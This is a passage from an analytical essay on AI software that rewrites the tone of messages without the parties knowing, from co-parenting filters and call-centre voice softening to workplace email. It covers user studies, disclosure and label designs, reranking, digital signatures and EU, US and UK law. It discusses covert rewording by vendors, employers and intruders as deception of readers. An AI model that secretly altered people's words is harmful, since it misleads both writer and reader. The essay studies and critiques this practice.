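One product for the first case is BestInterest, an app for separated parents. The user gives the other parent a new phone number, and the app filters whatever arrives there. In VanValkenburg and Gore's *Interview with Sol Kennedy, Founder of the Best Interest Parenting App*, Kennedy says the other parent doesn't need to know about the app. Karen Covy's *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace* reports that it rewrites messages in the third person by default, as a mediator might. For example, "Because you are always late, I'm reminding you to pick up the kids" becomes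 a statement that Sol would like you to pick up the kids. The app shows that the message contained more and keeps the original, which the user can open later or take to court.

The user therefore knows that the words on the screen aren't the ex-partner's. The ex-partner doesn't know about the filter, but nobody has a right to have their insults read immediately. The user could equally have asked a friend to read the messages first and pass on the practical parts. The ex-partner's consent seems unnecessary, though they could fairly complain if the filter got a pickup time wrong, or if the user showed someone else the filtered version as the ex-partner's own words.

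SoftBank has developed call-centre software that softens angry customers' voices. SoftBank (2024) called it "Emotion Canceling", and SoftBank (2026) announced its commercial launch as SoftVoice in February 2026. The software changes the pitch and inflection of the caller's voice but keeps the words, according to *SoftBank AI to soften complaining customers’ voices for BPOs* (2024). A firm could similarly use a language model to soften written complaints.

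Operators who know about the softening and can switch it off are in nearly the same position as the parent with the filter, except that their employer chose it and has its own interests. The employer might use the software to keep staff on calls that it ought to let them end, and an operator may not feel free to refuse. If the firm doesn't tell its staff, it is hiding a fact about their own working conditions from them. The customer also has a claim, though a weaker one. Someone who shouts because an engineer has missed three appointments wants the operator to know how angry they are, and an operator who hears a mild voice may treat the complaint as routine.

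Employers already control much of what goes out in their name. Few people who get a standard letter from a bank think the clerk who signed it chose "we value your custom", so making such letters warmer wrongs hardly anyone. Dana's email to Sam is different because he reads it as evidence about her. If her employer announces in a staff handbook that it will make all outgoing email warmer, she knows about the practice but still hasn't chosen the words. Suppose she sends a final warning to a supplier who has missed two deadlines, and the supplier receives a friendly reminder. When the supplier misses a third deadline, Dana will look as if she never took the problem seriously.

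In the imaginary platform case, Dana and Sam are arguing in a workplace chat, and the software softens every message in both directions. This is the most tempting case to excuse, because both people might be glad of the result, but each may make peace with someone who is still furious. A human mediator also restates complaints more gently, but both sides know they are hearing a mediator. The platform could also try to calm them openly. AppClose's *How do I use Co Parent Assist while messaging* describes a tool that warns separated parents about a harmful message before it goes out, offers a safer version, and lets them send the original anyway. Given that option, a platform would need a strong reason to reword messages secretly.

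### What people say they would accept

Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 people in France about similar cases involving voices. Participants read about an imaginary device that changes the emotion in a voice in real time. Depending on the scenario, it altered how the user sounded to others, how others sounded to the user, or how users heard themselves. In one scenario, it made angry customers less taxing for call-centre operators. Participants rated each use from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable).

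Participants gave the device an average rating of 6.49 when everyone involved knew about it. They then considered keeping it secret, assuming that secrecy would make it work better. They still accepted users hiding it from other people (6.08), but not a doctor or life coach hiding it from the user (3.3). It made no difference whether they imagined themselves or a stranger as the user.

The study's questions don't quite support the paper's conclusion that the only real obstacle is altering a speaker's voice without the speaker's knowledge. An operator's device might soften an angry caller's voice without the caller's knowledge, yet the study counts the caller among the other people from whom the user may hide the change. The rating of 3.3 is for deceiving the person who uses the device. The 6.08 is an average over all the scenarios, so we can't tell from it what participants thought about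 deceiving the caller.

The results do fit the view that a parent may filter messages without telling an ex-partner, and that a firm shouldn't secretly filter what its own staff hear. They are weaker evidence about an intruder, because in every scenario the device was supposed to help its user. The participants were mostly university students, with an average age of about 26, and they may feel differently about written words than about voices. The authors list a company, Alta Voce, among their affiliations.

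### The case for benign rewording

Trowbridge and colleagues, who proposed ambient tactical deception as an attack, ended their paper with a short discussion of "ambient tactical therapy". They mentioned an extension that hides the numbers of likes and friends on Facebook, and said its users reported that it made them calmer. They suggested that software that alters text without deception might create a more supportive environment for its users and remove posts that distress them.

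The argument is strongest for people who have to read the messages. A parent who shares custody with an abusive ex-partner has to know when to collect the children, and without a filter the abuse arrives in the same message. In a review on BestInterest's App Store page, one user described years of abuse by someone she still had to communicate with, and said the manipulation had been mentally overwhelming before she had the app. We can't tell from such reviews how often the app helps, but there is no reason to doubt that some people find it a great relief.

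Rewording might also make a message more accurate. If Byron is right that readers often take emails as colder than the writer intended, a little added warmth could bring Sam's reading closer to what Dana meant. Guerouaou and colleagues make a similar point about people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who speak through assistive technology and can't easily express emotion. For them, an artificial smile in the voice may correct a false impression.

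In Goupil and colleagues' experiment, altered voices had no significant effect on the feelings of speakers who noticed the alteration. If a benefit depends on people not noticing, telling them about each change could destroy it. This is a reason to leave individual changes unannounced, but not to keep the practice itself secret, because a person could still agree beforehand that software will make some changes.

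### Three objections

The case for benign rewording assumes that the software removes only what the reader doesn't need. Kennedy's own example casts doubt on this. An ex-partner calls the user a jerk and says to pick the children up at eight "or else", and the app shows a polite request to pick them up at eight. "Or else" is a threat, so removing it changes the content of the message as well as the tone. The user may need to know about the threat before deciding whether to go alone.

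BestInterest has some protection against this, since it passes on urgent messages at once and marks where it has left something out. But Kennedy told Covy that the AI isn't perfect, and the mark may not show whether the missing text was a threat or an insult. If the ex-partner grew angrier over several weeks, the filtered messages might all look much the same. Covy also asked whether a parent who got no quick reply would become angrier. Kennedy said the rage would burn out over time, but relying on that is risky if the ex-partner is violent.

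A second assumption is that the reader still gets an accurate enough picture of the writer. A parent who sees only calm messages might conclude that the ex-partner has mellowed, and agree to longer visits. Third-person wording makes this mistake less likely because it reminds the parent that the words come from the app. Sam would have no such reminder if a platform softened Dana's messages in her own voice. Added warmth makes his impression more accurate only if Dana meant to be warm, and the software has no certain way to detect that. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI made readers' impressions of what writers thought and felt less accurate on average.

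The benign case also depends on someone correcting the software's mistakes, and people can't correct a change they don't know about. Suppose the parents have agreed that the user will bring the children back at eight. The ex-partner then sends an angry message that also asks to make it nine, and the filter removes that request along with the insults. The user arrives at eight, finds nobody home and thinks the ex-partner has broken the agreement, while the ex-partner thinks the user ignored the message. Both have good reason to be angry, and only the user can open the original and find out what happened.

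## What disclosure and consent designs would change

The two parents fell out because a filter had removed a request to bring the children back an hour later. Reading the original message would have prevented this, unlike a notice at sign-up that the app edits messages. So whether disclosure breaks the chain, as stated in the fifth premise, depends on who learns of a change, when, and whether they can see the original wording.

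### Seven designs

Most of the available designs weaken premise 2, that people don't notice the change. Some could also weaken premise 3, that altered tone changes the reader's mood, or premise 4, that altered mood or tone changes judgement. A reader who knows that a curt phrase isn't Dana's has less reason to hold it against her. In the table, "inferred" means that there seems to be no experiment on the design, so the entry is based on reasoning about how the design would work.

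| Design | For the writer | For the reader | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General notice at sign-up | Weakens premise 2 slightly | No change, unless the reader signed up too | Inferred |
| Warning before use | Meant to weaken premise 2 | No change | Tested: no detectable effect on what writers did |
| Approval of each message | Breaks premise 2 if the writer reads closely | No change | Tested: writers accept most AI text as it stands |
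| Marked changes beside the original | Breaks premise 2 | No change, unless the reader sees the marks | Inferred for writers, partly tested for readers |
| Label for the reader | May cost the writer trust | Weakens premise 2, and premise 4 for warm messages | Tested |
| Reader access to the original | May expose a private draft | Breaks premise 2 and weakens premises 3 and 4, if the reader opens it | Inferred |
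| Consent from both sides | Reveals the practice but not each change | Reveals the practice but not each change | Inferred |

### Notices and warnings

A general notice states that software may change Dana's email at some point. By the time the software sharpens her message about the March report, she may have forgotten the notice, if she ever read it. Facebook relied on this kind of notice for its 2012 experiment, and people still objected.

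A fuller explanation of how an assistant works might not make writers more careful. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that the researchers had set up to put a language mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half had watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and half a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked. Those who watched the longer video found the assistant easier to use, but they accepted more of the flawed suggestions and their letters contained more errors (*d* = 0.67). Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

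That study was small. The better-informed group also had fewer native English speakers (42%, compared with 67%), although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. The videos explained how the assistant worked but didn't warn people about its mistakes.

Röttger and colleagues tested warnings on the 669 writers mentioned earlier, using pop-ups modelled on the accuracy warnings in products such as ChatGPT. One version said that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, which writers dislike. Another said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, which they like. A third combined both messages, and a control group saw no pop-up.

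None of the warnings reliably changed what writers did. In the control group, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. Each warning went to between 154 and 185 writers, who wrote about three topics each, so the experiment would have detected a warning that doubled the rate of editing but could easily have missed a change of five percentage points.

Warnings about biased autocomplete failed too. One reason may be that all these warnings described what AI tends to do in general. A warning such as "this version sounds more annoyed than yours" would give Dana a specific claim to check. It might work better, but nobody seems to have tried it.

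### Approving each message

If Dana has to approve each reworded email, the change is no longer hidden from her. But she may not read the new wording closely. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers left most of the AI paragraphs untouched, and when they did edit, they typically changed about 4% of the text.

Marking the changes would make checking easier. If the screen shows "Please send them" crossed out beside "I need them", Dana can see which words were replaced, whereas the participants in the choice-blindness experiments had to rely on memory. This should work well for a three-sentence email, but less well for a long one that the software had completely rewritten, because the marks would cover everything.

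Marks also show which words have changed, but not how the result will sound to Sam. Writers who have both versions may still not choose their own, as the political experiments showed.

### Making the software distort less

If warnings don't help writers catch distortions, developers could try to prevent the distortions instead. Preventing them would weaken the first premise, that software can change tone while keeping content, at least for tools that distort by accident. It would also help both Sam and Dana without either having to notice anything.

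Röttger and colleagues tried this with another 769 writers and 2,543 readers, focusing on AI's tendency to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. They first added a 113-word instruction to the model's prompt, telling it that AI exaggerates opinions, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. AI still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.4 points without the instruction, and the difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

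Reranking worked better. It means generating several versions of a text, scoring each one and keeping the best. The researchers did this in four steps:

1. They trained a model on readers' earlier ratings to predict, from an AI-written paragraph, how strongly readers would think the writer agreed with the proposition.
2. They trained another model to predict, from a writer's bullet points, how readers would rate the paragraph that the writer would have written alone.
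3. For each new set of bullet points, the AI wrote ten candidate paragraphs.
4. The software chose the candidate whose predicted extremity best matched the writer's own.

Extremity here means distance from 50, the midpoint of the scale. If $s_k$ is the predicted rating of candidate *k* and $s^*$ is the predicted rating of the writer's own paragraph, the mismatch is

$$\delta_k = |s_k - 50| - |s^* - 50|$$

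The software multiplied the mismatch by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme. It then picked the candidate with the smallest result, ignoring the sign.

Suppose the rating predicted from a writer's bullet points is 70, which is 20 points above the middle. A candidate predicted at 82 is 12 points too extreme and scores 0.688 × 12 = 8.3. A candidate predicted at 55 is 15 points too moderate and scores 0.448 × 15 = 6.7. The software would choose the candidate at 55 because its score is lower, even though 82 is closer to 70.

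The formula ignores which side the paragraph is on, so a candidate rated 30 would match this writer perfectly while arguing for the opposite position. A model that has the writer's bullet points should seldom produce such a paragraph, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models often reversed the position of tweets they were polishing. A real product would therefore need a separate check of which side the paragraph takes.

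Reranking to choose less extreme paragraphs cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. It also removed about a quarter of the boost that AI gave to writers' apparent confidence and clarity, because readers tend to see people with extreme opinions as confident and clear. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make their assistants less distorting unless someone finds a way round this trade-off.

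The method is also accurate only on average. The two prediction models were typically wrong by about 6 and 9 points, as large as the distortion they were meant to correct, so some paragraphs would still have come out more extreme than the writer.

A similar system could score several rewrites of Dana's email for how annoyed she seems, and keep the one whose score is closest to her original's. It would need ratings of work emails, ideally from people who know the writers. An operator could also use it to choose the coldest version, so it offers no protection against an operator who wants to distort the message.

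### What a label does to the reader's impression

Researchers have tested labels for readers much more than any other design. In most of these experiments, everyone reads the same message and only what they are told about AI use differs, so the results show the effect of the label itself.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine receiving a message from John, a friend who had worked with them on a neighbourhood event. For some, the message ended with a line saying that parts of it "were written with the help of AI". Everyone then rated John on traits such as kindness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a warmth score from 1 to 7.

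| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem much less warm when he apologised (about *d* = 1.3) or said thanks (about 0.9). It made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed the participant.

Khadpe and colleagues argue that a label makes any message weaker evidence about its sender. In a smaller study, they asked 119 people how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message. They divided the rating for the warm person by the sum of the two ratings, so a score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way about John's warmth. The apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39 without a label, and both scored 0.50 with one.

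The argument is well supported for warm messages. For cold ones, the changes were in the predicted direction in both studies, but none was statistically significant. When John blamed someone, the label clearly didn't make him seem colder, but it may not have made him seem warmer either.

If this carries over to work email, a label would remove much of the benefit of the softened version of Dana's message but do little to undo the harm from the sharpened one.

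A label may also leave the perceived tone of the message unchanged. In *Guidance for AI-Mediated Communication* (Diamond, 2024), 26 people rated 18 text messages, some labelled as AI-assisted and some as written without AI. Average tone ratings for the two labels differed by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 10. The sample was small and mostly students, but the results make a difference of more than about half a point unlikely. A label might therefore change what Sam thinks of Dana without making "I need them" any less unpleasant to read.

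### How much AI the reader imagines

The penalty is largest when readers believe that AI wrote everything. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. Those who learned that Alex had sent an AI-generated message unchanged thought far worse of Alex than those who learned that Alex had written every word (*d* = 1.69). This extreme case is a poor guide to how readers would react if software had edited one sentence.

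People who received no information about AI rated Alex just as highly as those who knew that Alex had written the message. Telling people that they couldn't know whether Alex had used AI lowered their opinion by *d* = 0.43. Zhu and Molnar used these results to estimate how likely this last group thought it was that AI had written the message. If people's impressions under uncertainty are a weighted average of their impressions in the two certain cases, then

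$$p = \frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.39 - (-0.94)} \approx 0.2$$

where 0.39, −0.94 and 0.13 are the average impressions of Alex in the human, AI and uncertain groups. So they thought there was about a one in five chance, although 46% of all the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

These results strongly support the premise that readers don't suspect anything. They are also evidence against vague labels. A notice on every email saying that it "may contain AI edits" would probably make people think a little less of every sender, including those who wrote every word themselves. Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that a second experiment with 654 people gave the same pattern seven months later, and that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else.

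Readers are more forgiving when AI has only lightly edited a message. In the study of managers' emails mentioned earlier, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 American professionals about a message congratulating a team (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Participants imagined that either they or their supervisor had sent it, with varying amounts of help from AI. When AI had made light edits, 93% agreed that the supervisor was the author. When AI had written most of the email from a short prompt that participants couldn't see, only 25% did. The share who thought the supervisor was sincere fell from 83% with light help to between 40% and 52% with heavy help (University of Florida, *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*).

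Participants could see which passages AI had written or edited, so this study is the closest anyone has come to testing how readers respond to marked changes. But the highlighting doesn't show what the writer would have written without AI. The study also seems to have had no version written entirely without AI, so it can't show whether light editing puts a manager at any disadvantage.

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) included a version in which AI had only helped refine the message. The 547 participants read a message by "JT" in favour of remote work, then learned who had written it. For a work email, trust in JT averaged 5.53 out of 7 if JT had written it alone, 5.38 if AI had helped refine it and 4.11 if AI had written all of it. The small gap between the first two figures could be due to chance. For a social media post, AI help lowered trust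 significantly, from 5.59 to 4.80.

The work email is the closest match to Dana's softened message, so an honest label might do her very little harm. But JT was arguing for a policy, while much of what softening adds to Dana's email is friendliness, and Khadpe and colleagues found that labels harm friendly messages most.

### Why writers stay silent

Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use gives writers a reason to hide it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

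The one thing worse than disclosing was for somebody else to reveal it. So a writer who cares only about being trusted would compare a certain small loss with an uncertain larger one. If disclosure costs *D*, exposure costs *E* and the chance of exposure is *p*, silence is the better choice whenever

$$pE < D$$

If being found out would hurt Dana twice as much as disclosing (a figure invented for illustration), she should stay silent unless she thinks the chance of being found out is more than 50%. For an ordinary email the chance is probably far lower, since readers rarely suspect AI and nobody is likely to investigate. Schilke and Reimann point out in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) that the penalty for disclosing falls on the people who follow a disclosure rule and can encourage others to conceal their use.

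Readers want AI use to be disclosed. Participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7. On average, they also said a disclosure wouldn't make them view a text more negatively, but their ratings of JT suggest otherwise, at least when AI had done all the writing.

People may also value openness mainly when they can compare it with secrecy. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research led by Zoe Purcell in which 477 British adults rated the acceptability of both open and secret AI use. They gave open use 3.41 out of 5 and secret use 2.72. When 765 Americans each rated only one kind, open use scored 56.87 out of 100 and secret use 53.62, and the difference wasn't significant. The data are from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used these tools. But Sam would be in the same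 position as the Americans, because he would see one labelled email from Dana and have no secretly edited one to compare it with.

Software could add the label automatically instead of leaving the decision to Dana, although an intruder who changed her message wouldn't add one. If she hadn't asked for the change, an automatic label reading "Written with the help of AI" would be unfair to her, because it suggests that she chose to hand over some of the work. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowers trust partly because it makes people seem less committed to their work and less authentic. A label reading "changed by the mail system after Dana sent it" would make clear that she wasn't responsible for the change.

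### Why a label can't undo the change

Suppose Sam receives the sharpened email with a label saying that AI edited it. He knows that some of the words may not be Dana's, but not which ones. The software might have removed a "please" or corrected a spelling mistake.

Sam doesn't know the direction of the change either. Suppose Dana's original message would have seemed like a 4 on a seven-point scale of friendliness, and the sharpened version seems like a 3. If Sam has heard that AI usually makes writing friendlier, he might subtract half a point to correct for this and conclude that her original was a 2.5. The label would then have made his impression less accurate.

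A label could still reduce the effect of mood on judgement. People discount a bad mood once they know its cause, so a label might stop Sam from taking his irritation out on the job candidate. But he needs to know what Dana wrote to judge her fairly.

Giving Sam the original would solve that problem if he reads it, but few people will click a link to check the wording of a routine request. If the software instead shows the original first and offers the reworded version as an option, Sam reads Dana's own words by default, and the sharpened version can't affect his mood unless he asks for it. But this design would defeat the purpose of a filter for abusive messages, where the user wants to avoid the original.

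### What a digital signature can prove

An "original" is useful only if it is genuine, and an intruder who can alter Dana's email could also alter the copy that claims to be her original. Digital signatures are the standard way to detect such tampering. They work like this:

1. Dana's email program creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret, and Sam gets the public key.
2. When Dana presses "send", the program runs her message through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter produces a completely different string.
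3. The program uses the private key to turn this string into a signature, and attaches the signature to the email.
4. Sam's program runs the message it has received through the same hash function, then uses Dana's public key to check whether the signature matches the result.

If *m* is the message that Dana's program signed, *m′* the one that reached Sam and *H* the hash function, the signature and the check are

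$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m'), \sigma)$$

For practical purposes, the check succeeds only if *m′* is identical to *m*. If an intruder on the mail server changes "Please send them" to "I need them", the check fails, and the intruder can't produce a new signature without Dana's private key. Sam can tell from the failure that something has changed, but not what. The check can also fail because a mailing list added a harmless footer.

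A signature can't reveal edits that software makes before step 2. If an assistant on Dana's computer sharpens the email as she sends it, her program signs the sharpened version and Sam's program confirms the signature is valid. This could make things worse for Dana, because she would seem to have vouched for words she never wrote.

The signature also cannot reveal edits made after step 4. The "Sorry" extension changed the text on the reader's own screen. A similar extension on Sam's computer could display different text after his program had checked the signature.

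An intruder could also remove the signature. Sam would then see an unsigned email, and would notice the change only if he expected Dana to sign her messages. He also has to be sure that the public key is hers, or the intruder could supply a false key along with a false signature.

Many organisations' mail servers already sign outgoing email using a system called DKIM. The signature shows that a message came through a particular organisation's mail system, but not that the sender chose the words. An employer's AI assistant could make an email sound warmer before the server signed it, and the signature check would still succeed.

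### Consent from both sides

Dana and Sam could agree in advance that software may calm their messages without announcing each change. This would answer both complaints about covert rewording, because Dana would have let the software speak for her and Sam would have agreed to its influence. But Sam might still not notice a particular change, and might still think better or worse of Dana because of it.

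He might also start to suspect changes where there were none. People who suspected their chat partner of using smart replies thought less of the partner, whether or not they were right. The month-long experiment with pairs of colleagues proposed earlier would show what happens in practice, because its participants would have given this kind of consent.

Consent is harder to get from groups. If Dana writes to five colleagues and each has a hypothetical 80% chance of having agreed to receive reworded messages, the chance that all five have is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The software could send the reworded email to those who had agreed and the original to the rest, but then colleagues discussing Dana's email would have different versions of it.

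### One email under three designs

Suppose Dana's employer gives its staff an assistant that makes requests firmer. On Monday it changes "Please send them by noon on Thursday" to "I need them by noon on Thursday". What Dana and Sam know depends on the design:

| Design | What Dana knows | What Sam knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice when Dana signed up | The assistant sometimes edits her email, but not that it changed this one | "I need them", which he takes to be Dana's words |
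| The same notice, plus a label on Sam's copy | The same, unless Sam mentions the label | AI changed something, but not what |
| Marked changes for Dana to approve, plus a link to the original for Sam | The assistant removed her "please", and she agreed | Dana wrote "please", then agreed to remove it |

With only the notice, the situation is much the same as if an intruder had changed the email. Sam may decide that Dana is annoyed, and Dana has no reason to think anything is wrong. With the label, Sam has a reason to ask Dana about the email. If the assistant works on the mail server, she can find her original in her sent folder and clear up the misunderstanding.

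The marked changes and the link give them both the most information, but that may not help Dana. Sam now has evidence that Dana saw the word "please" and chose to drop it, which looks more hostile than never having written it. She may have clicked "approve" without thinking, as many writers seem to, but he can't tell that from the link.

If the assistant had softened Dana's email instead, the link would show Sam a blunter draft that she had decided not to send. Most people would reasonably object to that, since choosing better words before sending a message is an ordinary part of writing. A product could avoid this by showing readers the original only when the writer hasn't approved the new wording, and keeping drafts private otherwise.

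## What the law requires of software that alters messages

No EU, US or UK law seems to deal specifically with software that changes the tone of a private message, so a vendor is mostly free to choose among these designs. But several general laws apply, including the EU's AI Act, laws against interception and computer misuse, and consumer law. They clearly forbid an intruder from sharpening Dana's email about the March report, but it is less clear what they require of a software vendor or Dana's employer.

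### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to mark text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or manipulate so that other software can detect it. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) attributes the delay to the 2026 amendments to the Act. The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider built the underlying model, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office would therefore supervise Gmail's assistant, which runs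 on Google's own Gemini models.

A mark would do little for Sam, because only software has to be able to read it. He would have to suspect the email and then run it through a detector. The voluntary code of practice on how providers can comply accepts a single layer of marking for plain text, which can't carry the signed metadata that files can. According to DLA Piper, text watermarks are less reliable in short passages, and providers may restrict the detection tool to verified experts. Dana's email is only three sentences long. Even if the check worked, Sam would learn only that AI had changed the text, not whether Dana had approved the change.

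By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Apple and Grammarly aren't on the list, so they must show in some other way that they comply with the same legal duty.

The Act requires visible labels only for deepfakes and for text published without human review to inform the public on matters of public interest, so Dana's email doesn't need one. Article 50(1) requires AI that interacts directly with people to identify itself as AI. This would cover an AI agent that answers Sam on Dana's behalf, but not a tool that helps her write. Software that rewords her email after she presses "send" fits neither description well, because nobody reviews the new wording and the software doesn't hold a conversation with Sam.

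### Whether a change of tone is substantial

The marking duty has an exception for AI that only assists with standard editing, and another for AI that doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission explains both exceptions in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

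Under the guidelines, editing is no longer standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The word "or" suggests that a change of style is enough, even if every fact stays the same. But one of the guidelines' examples of text that must be marked is a rewrite that changes "style, structure and meaning", which, read literally, would exclude a rewrite that changes only the tone. The exempt examples include "minor stylistic polishing" that doesn't change the style, but it is hard to think of an edit that fits this description.

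The softened version of Dana's email probably needs a mark because it adds a greeting and a line of thanks that she didn't write. Under the guidelines, standard editing doesn't involve generating new content. The sharpened version is harder to classify because it changes only a few words. It probably needs a mark too, since the guidelines use "or" when explaining both exceptions and "and" only in an example, but a vendor could reasonably argue the opposite.

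The guidelines also exempt translations, even though a translation can make a message sound curter. They exclude very short outputs such as single words too, so a tool that only deleted "please" might escape the duty. The code of practice doesn't settle these questions, because it doesn't define exactly where editing ends and manipulation begins.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans some manipulation outright. Going by the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Prohibited AI Practices*, all of the following must be true:

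1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes someone to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

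To count as an AI system, software has to infer from its input what output to produce. A language model does this, but the "Sorry" extension, which added one word by a fixed rule, probably doesn't.

A sharpened email isn't subliminal, because Sam can read every word of it. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official explanation of its purpose, gives sounds and images that people cannot perceive as examples of subliminal techniques. An intruder's rewording, though, is purposefully deceptive. It is harder to apply "purposefully" to a model that adds warmth by default, although an unintended effect can meet the next condition. The recital also says that a technique can count as manipulative when people know about it but can't resist it, so disclosure wouldn't automatically make manipulation legal. On this point the law is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

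The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. In the experiment with 16,880 work emails, AI editing made no detectable difference to whether people replied, let alone to any more important decision. The recital describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. One bad morning for Sam would not meet that description.

However, harm can build up over time and affect someone other than the person deceived. Suppose an intruder made Dana's emails harsher for months, and Sam came to think she was hostile and advised their manager not to renew her contract. Dana would have lost her income, although Sam was the one deceived. She would still have to show that the rewording changed his mind, which would be difficult if they had also disagreed about other things. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion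 of significant harm ambiguous.

Regulators are unlikely to extend the ban to milder cases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading because the ban carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The maximum for breaking the marking rule is €15 million or 3%. The 2026 amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, but no ban on rewording.

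### Reading a message and altering it

Software has to process an email before rewording it, so covert rewording can break a law against interception even if that law doesn't mention alteration. Computer misuse laws deal with alteration more directly.

| Law | What it says about reading | What it says about altering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU ePrivacy Directive | Countries must ban interception without the users' consent | Nothing specific |
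| EU directive on attacks against information systems | Countries must ban interception without right | Countries must ban altering data without right, except in minor cases |
| US Wiretap Act | Bans acquiring a message's contents in transit without consent | Nothing specific |
| US Stored Communications Act | Bans obtaining stored messages through unauthorised access | Bans altering them through unauthorised access |
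| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Bans obtaining information through unauthorised access | Bans damaging computers without authorisation, including the integrity of their data |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Bans interception without lawful authority | Nothing specific about changing the words |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Bans unauthorised access | Bans unauthorised acts intended to impair the reliability of data |

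Interception laws differ on whose consent is enough. The ePrivacy Directive requires the consent of "the users concerned", which most naturally means both Dana and Sam. UK law allows interception when both have agreed. Under the US Wiretap Act, one party's consent is generally enough, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for at least some kinds of communication.

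If Sam lets a company scan his incoming email for viruses, federal wiretap law may allow it to scan Dana's messages to him without her consent. His permission to scan doesn't mean that either of them has agreed to let the company change what she wrote. Requiring only one person's consent makes more sense for recording a phone call than for altering a message, because a recording leaves both people's words unchanged.

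It is also unclear whether automatic editing counts as interception if no human sees the message. The UK definition depends on whether the contents become available to a person other than the sender or intended recipient. If Dana's email goes through an editing program and straight to Sam, its contents may not have become available to anyone else. US courts have been more willing to treat automated processing as interception. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed over Gmail's automatic scanning of messages for advertising.

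Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act is probably the clearest of these laws on alteration. It covers a person who knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer and either intends to impair the reliability of data or is reckless about doing so. In *Zezev*, a 2002 extradition case, the High Court reasoned that data is unreliable if a computer records a message as coming from someone who didn't send it. Dana sent an email, but with different wording, so the same reasoning would probably apply.

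An act is unauthorised, however, when it lacks permission from someone entitled to decide what happens on that computer. That person may not be the author of the message. If Dana's employer owns the mail server, it can authorise a change to her email there without asking her.

### Hiding a feature in the terms

A vendor might mention in its terms of service that it "may edit messages to improve communication". Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the missing information would matter to their choices.

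In 2009 the FTC brought a case against the department store chain Sears over software it had invited customers to install. Sears had told them the software would track their "online browsing". It disclosed only in a long licence agreement that the software also collected information such as the contents of their shopping carts and online bank statements. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive, and Sears settled. A vendor that mentioned rewording only in its terms would be open to the same complaint, since few people would expect an email program to change their words after they press "send".

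Röttger and colleagues' experiments suggest that knowing about the edits would matter to at least some customers, though the vendor might reply that they would have wanted the edits anyway. Writers in the experiments often preferred the AI's version to their own, but they also objected to AI making their opinions seem more extreme.

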